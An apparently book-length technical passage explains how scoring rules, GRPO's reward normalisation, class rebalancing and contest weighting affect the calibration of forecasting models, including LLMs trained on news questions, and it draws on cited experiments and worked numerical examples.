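If a score's weights direct learning, training the same model under different scores should produce different forecasters. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* with the five scores in the table above. They trained a separate copy of GPT-OSS-120B, an openly available language model, under each score, using 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events with horizons of 7 to 90 days. The model read summaries of news from before a cutoff date, wrote out its reasoning and gave a probability, which the training program scored against the outcome.

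The runs differed only in the score. Each had the same number of training steps, with eight sampled answers per question, and used Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO without standard-deviation normalisation. Turtel and colleagues then tested each model on 965 other questions, sampling five forecasts per question. In the table, a higher log score is better, and the last column gives the average answer length in tokens.

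| Training score | Brier score | Log score | ECE | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.1653 | −0.513 | 0.043 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | −0.519 | 0.057 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | −0.527 | 0.054 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | −0.522 | 0.045 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | −0.554 | 0.095 | 2,692 |
| No training | 0.1861 | −0.559 | 0.110 | 663 |

Training under any of the scores helped. For comparison, always forecasting 28.5%, the share of test questions that resolved yes, would have given a Brier score of 0.204. The Brier-trained model was also the best at ranking questions. It gave a randomly chosen question that resolved yes a higher probability than one that resolved no 75% of the time, against 74% for the other trained models and 72% for the untrained one.

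It is much less clear whether each model became best at what its score emphasised. The log-trained and Brier-trained models came first on their own scores, but the other three did not. The Brier-trained model came first on the spherical score and on Beta(8,8), and the log-trained model came first on Beta(2,8). The model trained on Beta(8,8) came last of the five on that score. This may be because Beta(8,8) hardly distinguishes between forecasts far from 50%, so the model learned almost nothing from questions about unlikely events and missed lessons that would have helped it elsewhere. Turtel and colleagues also used the same training settings for every score, which may have suited some scores better than others.

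They then estimated why each model had improved, using a statistical model that splits differences in Brier score into bias, noise and information. Bias is the tendency of forecasts to be too high or too low on average. Noise is variation in the forecasts that is unrelated to the outcomes, and information is variation that tracks them. Each figure below is a percentage of the untrained model's Brier score, and a positive figure is an improvement.

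| Training score | From bias | From noise | From information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 6.1 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Brier | 5.8 | 0.4 | 3.7 |
| Spherical | 6.4 | −0.4 | 2.2 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.6 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.7 | −1.6 | 3.7 |

The log-trained and Brier-trained models have nearly the same total improvement, but more of the Brier-trained model's came from information and more of the log-trained model's came from reduced noise. This could matter when choosing between them, since averaging several forecasts removes some noise but can't add information that none of them contain. Taking the median of the five forecasts for each question did help the Brier-trained model slightly more, lowering its Brier score by 0.0038, versus 0.0026 for the log-trained model.

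Most of these comparisons rest on a single training run per score. Turtel and colleagues repeated only the log and Brier conditions, with three runs each, and the order on the Brier score reversed, with averages of 0.1651 for log training and 0.1662 for Brier training. Single runs under the same score differed by up to 0.0047, more than the spread among the best four models in the main results. The difference in information and noise remained in the repeated runs, but it may partly reflect answer length, because the Brier-trained model wrote more than twice as much as the log-trained one. With so few runs, it is hard to tell whether the score encouraged longer reasoning or the lengths differed by chance.

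The experiment also used only one model and one set of questions, and it provides little evidence about events with a chance of 1% or less. The program treated any forecast below 0.1% as 0.1%, which limited the log penalty for a surprise to about 6.9. The calibration error used ten equal bins, so everything below 10% fell into a single bin, where errors on 1% and 5% events can cancel.

### How much of a score comes from the base rate?

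For every training score except Beta(8,8), most of the improvement in the experiment came from reduced bias. The trained models also gave low probabilities much more often than the untrained one. Only 27% of the training questions resolved yes, so the untrained model's forecasts were probably too high overall, and training corrected this. A developer could have made much of that correction by lowering all the untrained model's forecasts by the same amount on the log-odds scale. Comparing the trained models with an untrained one adjusted this way would show how much they learned beyond this correction.

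*Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, by the forecasting company Mantic (Thinking Machines, March 2026), allows a similar comparison. Mantic trained the same GPT-OSS-120B on about 10,000 yes-or-no questions and tested it on a Metaculus tournament from the second quarter of 2025. The scores below are Metaculus Baseline scores, which have a maximum of 100.

| Forecaster | Points per question |
|---|---|
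| Always 50% | 0 |
| Always 18.8% | 22.3 |
| Untrained model | 38.6 |
| Trained model | 45.8 |

The 18.8% is the share of comparable questions that resolved yes in the previous quarter's tournament. Someone who forecast that number for every question without reading any would have earned more than half of the untrained model's points. Training raised the model's lead over this constant forecast from 16.3 points to 23.5.

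The constant's score also implies that about 22.6% of the test questions resolved yes. Knowing the exact figure would have raised the constant forecaster's score only from 22.3 to 22.9. So a rough base rate improves the score a lot, and making it more precise adds very little, at least when the base rate is around 20%.

Some of the 7.2 points gained in training may also come from learning the base rate, but probably not most of them. Mantic trained another version of the model without the company's research summaries and forecasting tools, and it gained only 3 points, though it could have learned the base rate just as easily. A bigger worry is that the training questions ran from August 2024 to December 2025, which includes the months of the test, so the model may have picked up some knowledge of how 2025 turned out.

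Mantic used the Brier score as the reward after finding that it made training more stable than the log score did. The company suggests this is because the Brier score has a worst possible value and the log score does not. The log score's heavy weight on rare events therefore has a disadvantage in training, since a single surprise can dominate an update.

### When the base rate changes after training

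A model that has learned one base rate can be badly wrong when the base rate changes. Suppose that a share π of events happened in training and a share π′ happen in use. If the evidence before events that happen looks the same as it did in training, and likewise for events that don't happen, the correct adjustment is

new odds = old odds × [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)]

If a model is trained on questions of which 27% resolve yes and then used on questions of which only 5% do, its odds should be multiplied by about 0.14. A forecast of 30% would then become 5.7%.

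This adjustment is right only if the model's forecasts don't already reflect whatever made events rarer. Suppose a model was trained mostly on questions about elections, with a few about coups, and now gets mostly questions about coups. The share of yes answers falls sharply. But if the model has already learned that coups are rare, its forecasts need no adjustment, and multiplying the odds would count the rarity twice. A small sample of resolved questions from the new mix can help distinguish the two cases. If the model's forecasts for those questions average 20% but only 5% of the events happen, the forecasts don't account for the change.

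### What rebalancing does to probabilities

Gilbert was not the only person to reply to Finley. In November 1884, the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce proposed a measure that gives no credit for always forecasting "no tornado". It takes the share of tornadoes that Finley had forecast and subtracts the share of other cases in which he had raised a false alarm:

28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.52

This measure gives each tornado 54 times the weight of each case without one. A forecaster maximises it by warning of a tornado whenever the chance is above the base rate of 1.8%. That may be a sensible rule for issuing warnings, but a forecaster who stated probabilities as if tornadoes were 54 times as common would greatly overstate the risk.

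When one outcome is rare, developers often do something similar to training data. They rebalance it until both outcomes are equally common, either by deleting common cases or by duplicating rare ones. A popular method called SMOTE instead creates artificial rare cases that lie between real ones. All three methods are forms of outcome-dependent weighting, which multiplies a fitted model's odds by the ratio of the weights. If 1% of cases were events before rebalancing, the ratio is 99, and the model should predict about 50% for a case with a true risk of 1%.

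van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, measured this distortion in simulated medical data. They fitted logistic regressions to data rebalanced by each of the three methods, in 24 scenarios with 2,000 runs each, and tested the models on 100,000 new cases with the original share of events. The table gives the amount by which the models' log-odds were too high. The prediction is ln((1 − π)/π), where π is the original share of events.

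| Original share of events | Predicted excess | Measured excess (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.6 | 4.5 or more |
| 10% | 2.2 | 2.1 or more |
| 30% | 0.85 | 0.7 or more |

An excess of 4.5 in the log-odds multiplies the odds by 90. Models fitted to the original data were off by no more than 0.05. Rebalancing didn't make the models any better at ranking cases by risk. It helped them catch more of the events when a doctor acts on any risk above 50%, but lowering that threshold for the original model had about the same effect.

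The same thing happens with real patients. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues retrained models on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients in *Tipping the Balance* (2026). The median increase in the Brier score was between 0.029 and 0.080, depending on the rebalancing method, and the models' ability to rank patients stayed about the same or got slightly worse. In one dataset, 7.4% of patients admitted with sepsis died in hospital. The Brier score was 0.067 without rebalancing and about 0.225 with any of the three methods, while a constant forecast of 7.4% would have scored 0.069. The log-odds were off by 2.53 or 2.54, close to the 2.53 that the formula predicts.

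Rebalancing seemed to help with ranking in one instance. For predicting low blood sugar in intensive care, deleting common cases raised the chance of ranking a random event above a random non-event from 88% to 91%, but it worsened the Brier score from 0.016 to 0.118.

Rebalancing methods have stayed popular partly because their developers rarely check the resulting probabilities. In *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026) examined 71 studies in this field and found none that reported a measure of calibration. The most common measure was the geometric mean of the shares of events and non-events that a model classifies correctly. Like Peirce's measure, it rewards a model for predicting the rare outcome more often. In their own benchmark of 636 combinations of dataset and learning method, SMOTE improved the geometric mean in 531 and worsened the Brier score in 470.

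The distortion can be extreme when the event is very rare. The review *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* describes a model whose developers gave a weight of 124/125 to people who died by suicide and 1/125 to everyone else. If the model's predictions fully reflected those weights, a person with a true risk of 1 in 125 would be given a predicted risk of 50%.

A developer can undo the shift by dividing the odds by the ratio of the weights, using the earlier formula for recovering a forecaster's belief. This assumes that the weights shifted the model's odds by the full ratio. Weights may have little effect on large networks trained for many passes, as Byrd and Lipton found, and dividing those networks' odds by 99 would then make the forecasts far too low. It is safer to estimate the shift from data with the original share of events. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues did this by refitting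 only the constant term of the regression, which nearly eliminated the average error in log-odds.

That doesn't repair everything. Deleting common cases from a sample of 2,500 with 1% events leaves about 25 events and 25 non-events, and no later adjustment can recover the information in the deleted cases. SMOTE often made predictions too extreme as well as too high. Intharah and colleagues also cite a 2025 simulation study by Carriero and colleagues in which recalibration couldn't always repair the damage. The evidence is fairly strong that someone who wants probabilities does better to train on the original data and choose a lower threshold for action.

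A developer may still want to train a forecasting model more on rare events. Adding more questions about coups or epidemics, whatever their outcomes, won't distort the model's probabilities as long as it can identify the kind of event from the question. Adding extra questions that resolved yes would distort those probabilities.

### How many questions does it take to tell 1% from 2%?

Suppose two forecasters answer the same questions about independent rare events, one always saying 1% and the other always saying 2%. Under the log score, the second forecaster gains ln 2 = 0.693 on the first for each event that happens and loses 0.010 for each one that doesn't. One event outweighs 68 non-events, so the forecaster who says 2% scores better whenever more than 1.44% of the events happen. The table shows how often the wrong forecaster scores better by chance.

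| Resolved questions | True chance is 1%, but "2%" is ahead | True chance is 2%, but "1%" is ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 26% | 40% |
| 500 | 13% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 8% | 10% |
| 2,000 | 3% | 3% |

It takes about 1,700 questions to bring both figures below 5%. The Brier score doesn't help, because it puts the dividing line at 1.5% instead of 1.44% and so nearly always produces the same winner. The log score penalises the error more, but it also increases the effect of luck by about the same proportion.

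Telling 50% from 51% with the same reliability would take about 27,000 questions, or 16 times as many. The log penalties for the two errors differ by roughly the same ratio, because the log penalty measures how quickly evidence builds up against a wrong probability. The Brier score penalizes the two errors equally, although one of them can be detected with far fewer questions.

Few forecasting tests have close to 1,700 questions about 1% events. The test by Turtel and colleagues had 965 questions, and sampling five forecasts for each didn't add outcomes. Real events are also rarely independent. If a hundred questions are about defaults by different banks, one financial crisis could determine many of the answers at once, so the questions provide much less evidence than a hundred independent events would.

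The shortage affects training as well as testing. If a model sees 100 independent questions about 1% events, there is a 37% chance that none of the events happens. In that case, forecasting 0% scores best on those questions, and every reward pushes the model toward it. Under the log score, a single such event later could lose the model more than it gained on all the other questions. Under the Brier score, going from 1% to 0% adds only 0.0001 to the expected penalty, so the developer might never notice the error.

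## How do training algorithms reweight questions?

The training algorithm can change how much each question counts, even after a developer has chosen the questions and the scoring rule. GRPO, for example, divides the rewards for each question by their standard deviation, which changes the question's weight. When answers are probabilities rather than simply right or wrong, this division also gives yes and no outcomes different weights, which can teach a model to give probabilities that are too extreme.

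### Eight answers to one question

Suppose the question is a math problem, and a program scores each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO works in four steps.

1. The model writes eight answers, which differ because it picks words partly at random, and the checker scores them. Suppose two are right.
2. The training program subtracts the group's average score, 0.25. This leaves 0.75 for each right answer and −0.25 for each wrong one.
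3. It divides these numbers by the standard deviation of the eight scores, 0.43, plus a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. Each right answer now has an "advantage" of 1.73 and each wrong one an advantage of −0.58.
4. It adjusts the network so that answers with positive advantages become more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

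Step 3 causes the problem. Step 2 doesn't change which answer is best, for the same reason that subtracting the crowd's score from a forecaster's doesn't. The group's average includes the answer that the program is scoring, but this only makes the expected update an eighth smaller on every question.

### Right-or-wrong answers

Let p be the chance that the model answers a question correctly. Without step 3, every question has the same weight, and training maximises the average of p. In a large group, the standard deviation of right-or-wrong scores is √(p(1 − p)), so dividing by it gives each question the weight

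1/√(p(1 − p))

The weight is 2 for a question the model solves half the time and 4.6 for one it solves 5% or 95% of the time. Raising a success rate from 5% to 6% therefore counts about 2.3 times as much as raising one from 50% to 51%. (The hard question may still move the network less overall, because its success rate is usually harder to change.)

GRPO maximises 2·arcsin√p instead of p, because the slope of 2·arcsin√p is this weight. By the chain rule, the slope of arcsin√p is 1/√(1 − p) × 1/(2√p), and doubling that gives 1/√(p(1 − p)).

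*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) called the effect a "question-level difficulty bias". It proposed Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right", which leaves out step 3 and a separate division by answer length.

Like GRPO, some other training methods maximise something different from the success rate. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, showed that several popular methods each maximise the average of some increasing function of p. The table gives the weights implied by four of these functions, relative to the weight of a question the model solves half the time.

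| Method | Function of p | Weight at 5% | Weight at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reward, or Dr. GRPO | p | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 2·arcsin√p | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| GRPO, dividing by the variance instead | ln(p/(1 − p)) | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Training on right answers only | ln p | 10 | 0.5 |

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to p itself. All of them are highest when the model answers every question correctly. As with the fitted models discussed earlier, the weights therefore matter only if the model can't reach that point or training stops before it does.

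These weights also depend on the groups being very large, but developers often sample only eight or sixteen answers. If all the answers in a group of eight are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question that time. The chance of this is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. The next table gives that chance and the weight averaged over all groups of eight. The weight is again relative to a question with a 50% success rate.

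| Success rate | Weight, very large groups | Weight, groups of eight | Groups of eight with no signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1% |
| 20% or 80% | 1.25 | 1.14 | 17% |
| 5% or 95% | 2.3 | 1.33 | 66% |
| 1% or 99% | 5.0 | 1.41 | 92% |

With eight answers per question, the extra weight on extreme questions is modest and never rises much above 1.4. When only one of the eight answers to a hard question is right, it gets a large advantage of 2.65, but usually there is no right answer to reward.

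In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) calculated how many problems would give no signal in Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems that Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. With groups of eight attempts, 44% of the problems would give no signal. With groups of 64, 17% still would, partly because the model had solved 7.2% of the problems every time and 4.0% never.

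Extreme problems, those with a success rate below 10% or above 90%, contribute an estimated 13.9% of the total update in very large groups without the division and 24.7% with it. In a simulation with groups of eight, the division raised their share only from 14.3% to 17.0%. At common group sizes, the missing signal seems to matter more than the difficulty bias.

### The case for weighting hard questions more

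Some researchers think hard questions should count for more. In the simulation by Bay and Yearick, the average success rate on the hardest quarter of the problems reached 99% with the division and 88% without it. A third method, DAPO, discards groups that give no signal and samples replacements. It was the fastest of the three but needed 3.5 times as many answers.

The simulation does not test the main argument against extra weight, because each of its 6,000 problems had its own parameter and learning one could not interfere with learning another. GRPO also divides each step by a number that is at most 0.5, which at least doubles the step's size, so some of its lead may come from faster learning in general.

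Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, argue that GRPO gives right answers to hard questions too little weight. Suppose a model solves a problem 5% of the time. In groups of eight answers that include both right and wrong ones, the average success rate is about 15%. GRPO subtracts the group's success rate from each answer's score, so it subtracts too much from right answers in these groups.

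This argument is weaker than it sounds, because the groups with no signal bring the average back to 5%, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the bias disappears when they average over all groups. Their experiments are better evidence. The team increased the advantages of right answers to questions that were hard for the model at that stage of training, and reduced them for easy questions. Qwen3-4B's average score on five mathematics tests rose from 46.5% to 48.7%. On one of those tests, the modified method did 3.4% better on the harder problems and about the same on the easier ones. Averages also rose for two other models.

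Extra weight on hard questions can help in mathematics, where a model that solves a problem 5% of the time might eventually solve it every time. But a model can't learn to be right every time about forecasting questions that are hard because their true probability is 50%.

### Why the division distorts probabilities

In forecasting, the reward is usually a proper score, such as the Brier score with its sign reversed so that higher is better. All eight answers to a question are scored against the same outcome. Suppose the true chance of the event is 70%, and the model's forecasts are 50%, 60%, 65%, 70%, 70%, 75%, 80% and 90%. If the event happens, the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.071. If it doesn't, they have a standard deviation of 0.161, because the high forecasts then score very badly.

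The table shows the advantages of four of these forecasts. The averages assume that 70% of such questions resolve yes.

| Forecast | Advantage if yes | Advantage if no | Average advantage | Average without the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −2.08 | 1.57 | −0.99 | −0.027 |
| 70% | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.013 |
| 80% | 0.89 | −0.85 | 0.37 | 0.003 |
| 90% | 1.32 | −1.90 | 0.35 | −0.027 |

The honest forecast of 70% does best without the division, as it should under a proper score. Dividing makes 80% and 90% both do better than 70%, so training will make those forecasts more common.

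Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, explain the distortion with a formula. Let σ₁ be the typical spread of the rewards in a group if the event happens and σ₀ the spread if it doesn't. In a large group, the average advantage of a forecast is approximately

p × (its reward if yes − group average if yes)/σ₁ + (1 − p) × (its reward if no − group average if no)/σ₀

The division therefore gives a yes the weight 1/σ₁ and a no the weight 1/σ₀. These are outcome-dependent weights, and the general formula for the distorted report gives the forecast that training now favours:

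q* = (p/σ₁) / (p/σ₁ + (1 − p)/σ₀)

If p is 0.7 and the "no" spread is twice the "yes" spread, q* is 0.7/(0.7 + 0.15), or about 82%. In the example with eight forecasts, the "no" spread is 2.3 times the "yes" spread, and q* is 84%.

The Brier score makes the "no" spread larger. Near 70%, raising a forecast by one percentage point improves the Brier reward by about 0.006 if the event happens and worsens it by about 0.014 if it doesn't. When 70% of events happen, these gains and losses balance (0.7 × 0.006 = 0.3 × 0.014), which makes 70% the best forecast. But if the eight forecasts are close together, the two spreads are also in the ratio of 6 to 14. Dividing by the spread cancels that difference, so a yes pushes the forecasts up just as hard as a no pushes them down, and the forecasts rise because yeses are more common.

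The same is true of the log score and any other smooth, strictly proper score. When the forecasts are close together around some value q, the odds of the new target are the honest odds multiplied by the odds of q. If the true chance is 70%, forecasts near 70% have a target of 84%. Once they reach 84%, the target is 93%, and at 93% it is 97%. The target stays above the forecasts until they reach the highest probability the model can output. For any event with a chance below 50%, the forecasts fall to the lowest. In effect, the division turns a proper score into the absolute error, under which the best report is always 0 or 1.

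If the model's forecasts are scattered evenly between 0% and 100% early in training, the two spreads are equal, so the distortion is small. It grows as the forecasts settle around the right answer, when a developer would expect training to be nearly finished.

The division also shifts weight from questions on which the model's forecasts vary widely to questions on which they are already consistent. If all eight forecasts are between 69% and 71%, their rewards hardly differ, but the division enlarges these differences until they count as much as those between forecasts of 20% and 90%.

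### Does this happen in training?

Bereket and Leskovec tested GRPO against three methods that don't divide by the group's spread. The first was GRPO with that division removed. The second, RLOO, subtracts the average reward of the other answers in the group. The third, PPO, trains a separate model to predict the reward and subtracts the prediction. The reward was the log score in every case.

Their first experiment used 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories. Each category had a different chance of a yes, drawn at random between 0 and 1. The "model" was only a table of adjustable numbers that set how often it gave each forecast from 1% to 99% in each category, so it could easily have learned every probability correctly.

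Their second experiment used real biological data. Researchers had turned down about 2,000 genes in human cells, one at a time, and measured how the activity of other genes changed. Bereket and Leskovec trained the language model Qwen3-4B to predict whether turning down a given gene would strongly affect a given pattern of activity, and tested it on genes it had not seen in training. In the table, "ranking" is the chance that the model gives a higher probability to a random question whose answer is yes than to a random question whose answer is no.

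| Method | ECE, artificial | Ranking, artificial | ECE, genes | Ranking, genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 75% | 0.292 | 69% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 82% | 0.036 | 72% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 82% | 0.040 | 72% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 82% | 0.038 | 72% |

On the artificial questions, GRPO training produced forecasts of 99% for every category with a true chance above one half and 1% for every other category, as expected from the argument about the moving target. These forecasts were on the right side of 50% for 75.1% of the questions. A forecaster who is 99% confident but right 75.1% of the time has a calibration error of 0.239, which matches the table. The ranking got worse because two forecast values can't separate 20 categories.

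All four methods put their forecasts on the right side of 50% equally often on the artificial questions, and 67% or 68% of the time on the genes, so a developer who checked only this measure would have missed the problem.

The artificial experiment is strong evidence for the mechanism because nothing else differed between the two versions of GRPO and the true probabilities were known. Bereket and Leskovec also varied the number of updates per batch of answers and the limit on the size of each update, and neither change made a noticeable difference.

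The gene experiment probably overstates how much calibration a careful developer would lose. GRPO's reward on separate validation questions began to fall early in training, but Bereket and Leskovec tested a late version of the model because they wanted to see where training led. Stopping when the reward began to fall would have produced a better-calibrated model. Bereket and Leskovec also rebalanced the data so that half the answers were yes, though strong effects are rare in the original experiment. Even the well-calibrated models would therefore overstate the chance of a strong effect for a gene picked at random.

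They didn't train any model with the Brier score, but they calculated the advantages it would produce and found the same pull towards overconfidence.

### More than two outcomes

Many forecasting questions have several possible answers, such as which of five candidates will win. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, extended the analysis to these questions. AlphaBet is a system that trains a language model to search for news and forecast from it, at several dates before each question resolves. Let p_k be the probability of outcome k given the evidence the model has found, and σ_k the spread of the rewards if outcome k happens. For a very large group in which every forecast uses the same evidence, they proved that the update favours the forecast

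q*_k = (p_k/σ_k) / Σ_j (p_j/σ_j)

leaving out the tiny constant in the denominators. The honest forecast remains the best one only if all the spreads are equal.

The shift is towards overconfidence if the likelier outcomes have the smaller spreads, because the target is then more extreme than the honest forecast. Otherwise the target can be flatter, or it can move probability from one outcome to another. Suppose three outcomes have chances of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the spread is twice as large for the first as for the other two. The target is then 33%, 40% and 27%, which makes the second outcome the favourite although the first is likeliest.

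The target can also be flatter than the true probabilities when there are only two outcomes. If the true chance is 70% but the model's forecasts are all close to 30%, the target is 50%. As the forecasts rise towards the target, it rises too, and with two outcomes and closely grouped forecasts, the process still ends in overconfidence.

Ye and colleagues then trained the language model GLM-4.5-Air with and without the division for each of two rewards, the Brier score and the log score. They tested each version on 230 later events from Polymarket, with 3,188 forecasts in all. The untrained model had a Brier score of 0.731 on the 0-to-2 scale used below.

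| Reward | Division | Brier score | Invalid forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | Yes | 0.763 | 121 |
| Brier | No | 0.673 | 3 |
| Log | Yes | 0.779 | 10 |
| Log | No | 0.687 | 13 |

With the division, training made the model worse. Under the Brier reward, part of the gap comes from invalid forecasts, which received the worst possible score of 2. Excluding them narrows the gap from 0.090 to about 0.043. Under the log reward, invalid forecasts were rare in both versions and account for almost none of the gap.

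When Ye and colleagues compared only forecasts that were valid in both versions, the division still made the scores significantly worse, but it had no significant effect on how often the outcome the model rated most likely was correct. Most of the worsening was in reliability, the part of the Brier score that measures miscalibration. The model had become overconfident, with probabilities that were too extreme, although the theorem doesn't require the shift to be in that direction.

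This experiment is good evidence that the problem affects realistic forecasting systems, though it covers only one base model, and its statistical tests don't account for chance differences between training runs. It also goes beyond what the theorem covers, because AlphaBet's forecasts in a group can be based on different evidence. Each attempt runs its own searches, so the spread of the rewards partly reflects what each attempt happened to find.

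### Forecasting projects that drop the division

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in a 14-billion-parameter model trained on 10,000 Polymarket questions. With ordinary GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the range, and many were exactly 0 or 1. On a question about whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, the model's reasoning put the chance at "almost zero", and its forecast was 0. Without GRPO's division step, only 7.9% of forecasts were that extreme.

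Extreme forecasts aren't always wrong, so these percentages don't measure calibration. But Turtel and colleagues later used 110,000 questions to train a version without the division, and its calibration error was 0.054, compared with 0.089 for the untrained model.

AlphaBet also drops the division, as does OpenForecaster, according to Ye and colleagues. The experiment that trained one model under five proper scores left it out too. The division would have replaced each score's own incentives with a pull towards the extremes, so its absence matters for interpreting that experiment.

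One reason to keep some kind of division is that it makes updates similar in size across questions. Without it, a few very bad forecasts can dominate training, though the Brier score limits this danger somewhat because it has a worst possible value. When Turtel and colleagues removed the division, their model sometimes switched between English and Chinese mid-sentence or wrote nonsense, so they added penalties for both.

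A simple compromise is to divide by the spread of rewards across a whole batch of questions, which Liu and colleagues describe as the usual practice in reinforcement learning. If a batch has hundreds of questions, the outcome of any one of them barely affects the divisor, so a question gets nearly the same weight whether it resolves yes or no. The distortion should then be tiny, as it is for skill scores computed over a large set of questions.

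### Long and short answers

The original GRPO formula also averages each answer's update over its tokens, the units of text that a language model produces one at a time. Suppose two answers both have an advantage of −1, and one has 200 tokens while the other has 2,000. Each token in the short answer gets a push of −0.005, and each token in the long one gets −0.0005. Training therefore discourages bad answers less if they are long. Among good answers, short ones get more encouragement per token.

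Liu and colleagues argue that this partly explains why models' reasoning grows steadily longer during training, which many people had taken as a sign that the models were learning to reflect. When they removed both divisions, wrong answers stopped getting longer and the models did about as well on mathematics tests. They also found the division by length in several popular implementations of PPO, although PPO's own formula doesn't include it.

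Two other papers support this account. In *RL in Name Only?* (2025), models trained on both right and wrong answers wrote longer answers than models trained on right answers alone, as the formula predicts. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compares training on only right answers with training on only wrong ones, and reports the same pattern of test results with and without the division by length. So the division may affect answers' length more than their quality.

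Dividing by length does less harm to forecasting than dividing by spread. An answer's length is fixed before the question resolves, so dividing by it gives yes and no the same weight, and the honest forecast still has the highest expected reward. But a model might be slow to unlearn long arguments for bad forecasts. Bereket and Leskovec turned this division off in their gene experiment, so it can't explain the overconfidence they found there.

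### Penalties for invalid answers

When a model's answer contains no usable probability, the developer has to decide what reward it gets. Turtel and colleagues gave such answers −1 in training, the worst possible Brier reward. In testing, they counted them as forecasts of 50%, which carry a penalty of 0.25. Using the milder rule in training would be risky, because a model whose forecasts on some kind of question average a penalty above 0.25 could improve its reward by giving invalid answers.

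AlphaBet gives invalid answers the worst possible score and subtracts a further penalty for breaking the required format. Ye and colleagues proved that the format penalty doesn't change the best forecast, as long as the model can produce that forecast in a valid format. The penalty is then zero for the best answer and can only lower the reward of other answers.

The log score has no lower limit, so Ye and colleagues set one at the logarithm of 0.001. Invalid answers receive this score, as do forecasts that gave the actual outcome less than a 0.1% chance. This makes the score slightly improper. A forecaster who believes an event has a 0.05% chance has a better expected score by reporting 0%, because the penalty if the event happens is the same either way.

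These penalties can have side effects if the program also divides by the group's spread. Suppose an invalid answer that gets −1 replaces the 50% forecast among the eight in the earlier example. If the event happens, the valid forecasts have rewards between −0.16 and −0.01, far above the invalid one, so the spread rises from 0.071 to 0.307. If the event doesn't happen, the valid rewards are already poor, and the spread rises only from 0.161 to 0.200. The "yes" spread is now the larger one, so the target falls from 84% to about 60%. Training could therefore push the same model towards overconfidence with one group of answers and towards underconfidence with the next, depending on whether one of the answers was invalid. As invalid answers become rarer during training, the push towards overconfidence would become the stronger effect.

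The division can also magnify small penalties. Suppose all eight answers to a mathematics problem are wrong and one of them loses 0.01 points for bad formatting. After the division, that answer has an advantage of −2.65, the same as a single wrong answer would get among seven right ones. *EFRame* (2025) describes this problem for rewards that combine correctness with extras such as length or format. When all the answers in a group get the same correctness score, the extras determine the whole update, and a wrong answer can earn a positive advantage just for being short.

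## How do short and long forecasts share the score?

Organisers can score a forecast every day its question stays open, so a question that lasts a year produces 26 times as many scores as one that lasts two weeks. How they combine those scores determines how much long-range forecasting counts.

Suppose a contest has one question of each length. The table shows each question's weight under four methods. The last method scores the short question on three dates and the long one on ten, evenly spaced from opening day. The final column gives the share of the total weight placed on forecasts made with two weeks or less to go.

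| Method | Two-week question | One-year question | Two weeks or less to go |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score each, on opening day | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Daily average for each question | 50% | 50% | 52% |
| Sum of all daily scores | 4% | 96% | 7% |
| Sum over forecast dates | 23% | 77% | 23% |

Suppose forecaster A has a Brier score of 0.10 on the short question and 0.25 on the long one, while B has 0.20 on both. If the questions count equally, A wins with an average of 0.175 to B's 0.200. B wins if the long question counts more than twice as much as the short one, as it does under both sums.

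Daily averaging treats the questions equally, but it still puts more than half the weight on the last two weeks before a deadline, so some organisers prefer to add up scores instead. Cleaning the Glass' *Predict Scoring FAQ*, for a contest that adds up scores hour by hour, tells entrants that short questions "won't swing scores much" and that an early, accurate season-long forecast will earn the most points.

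### Days without a forecast

The US intelligence tournament that Merkle and Hartman describe used the daily average for each question. The Good Judgment Project, the research team that first identified superforecasters, competed in it. Teams had to supply a forecast every day, but individual volunteers often joined a question late, so comparing volunteers requires a rule for the missing days.

*Individual foresight* (Schuler, Murmann and colleagues, 2025) lists 22 studies of such forecasters, 19 of which left the missing days out of the score. This rewards waiting, because questions usually get easier as news arrives. In an invented example, a forecaster expects a Brier score of 0.24 for the first 50 days of a 100-day question and 0.10 for the rest. The crowd averages 0.22 in the first half.

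| Score for a missing day | Start on day 1 | Start on day 51 |
|---|---|---|
| None, the day is left out | 0.170 | 0.100 |
| The crowd's average | 0.170 | 0.160 |
| 0.25, as for a forecast of 50% | 0.170 | 0.175 |

Only the last rule gives this forecaster a reason to start at once.

Metaculus uses both rules for filling in missing days. It gives a forecaster a score of zero for the time before their first prediction. After that, each forecast stands until the forecaster changes it, and counts in proportion to the time it stood. Zero is what a forecast of 50% earns on the Baseline score, and what matching the others' average earns on the Peer score, which compares forecasters with each other.

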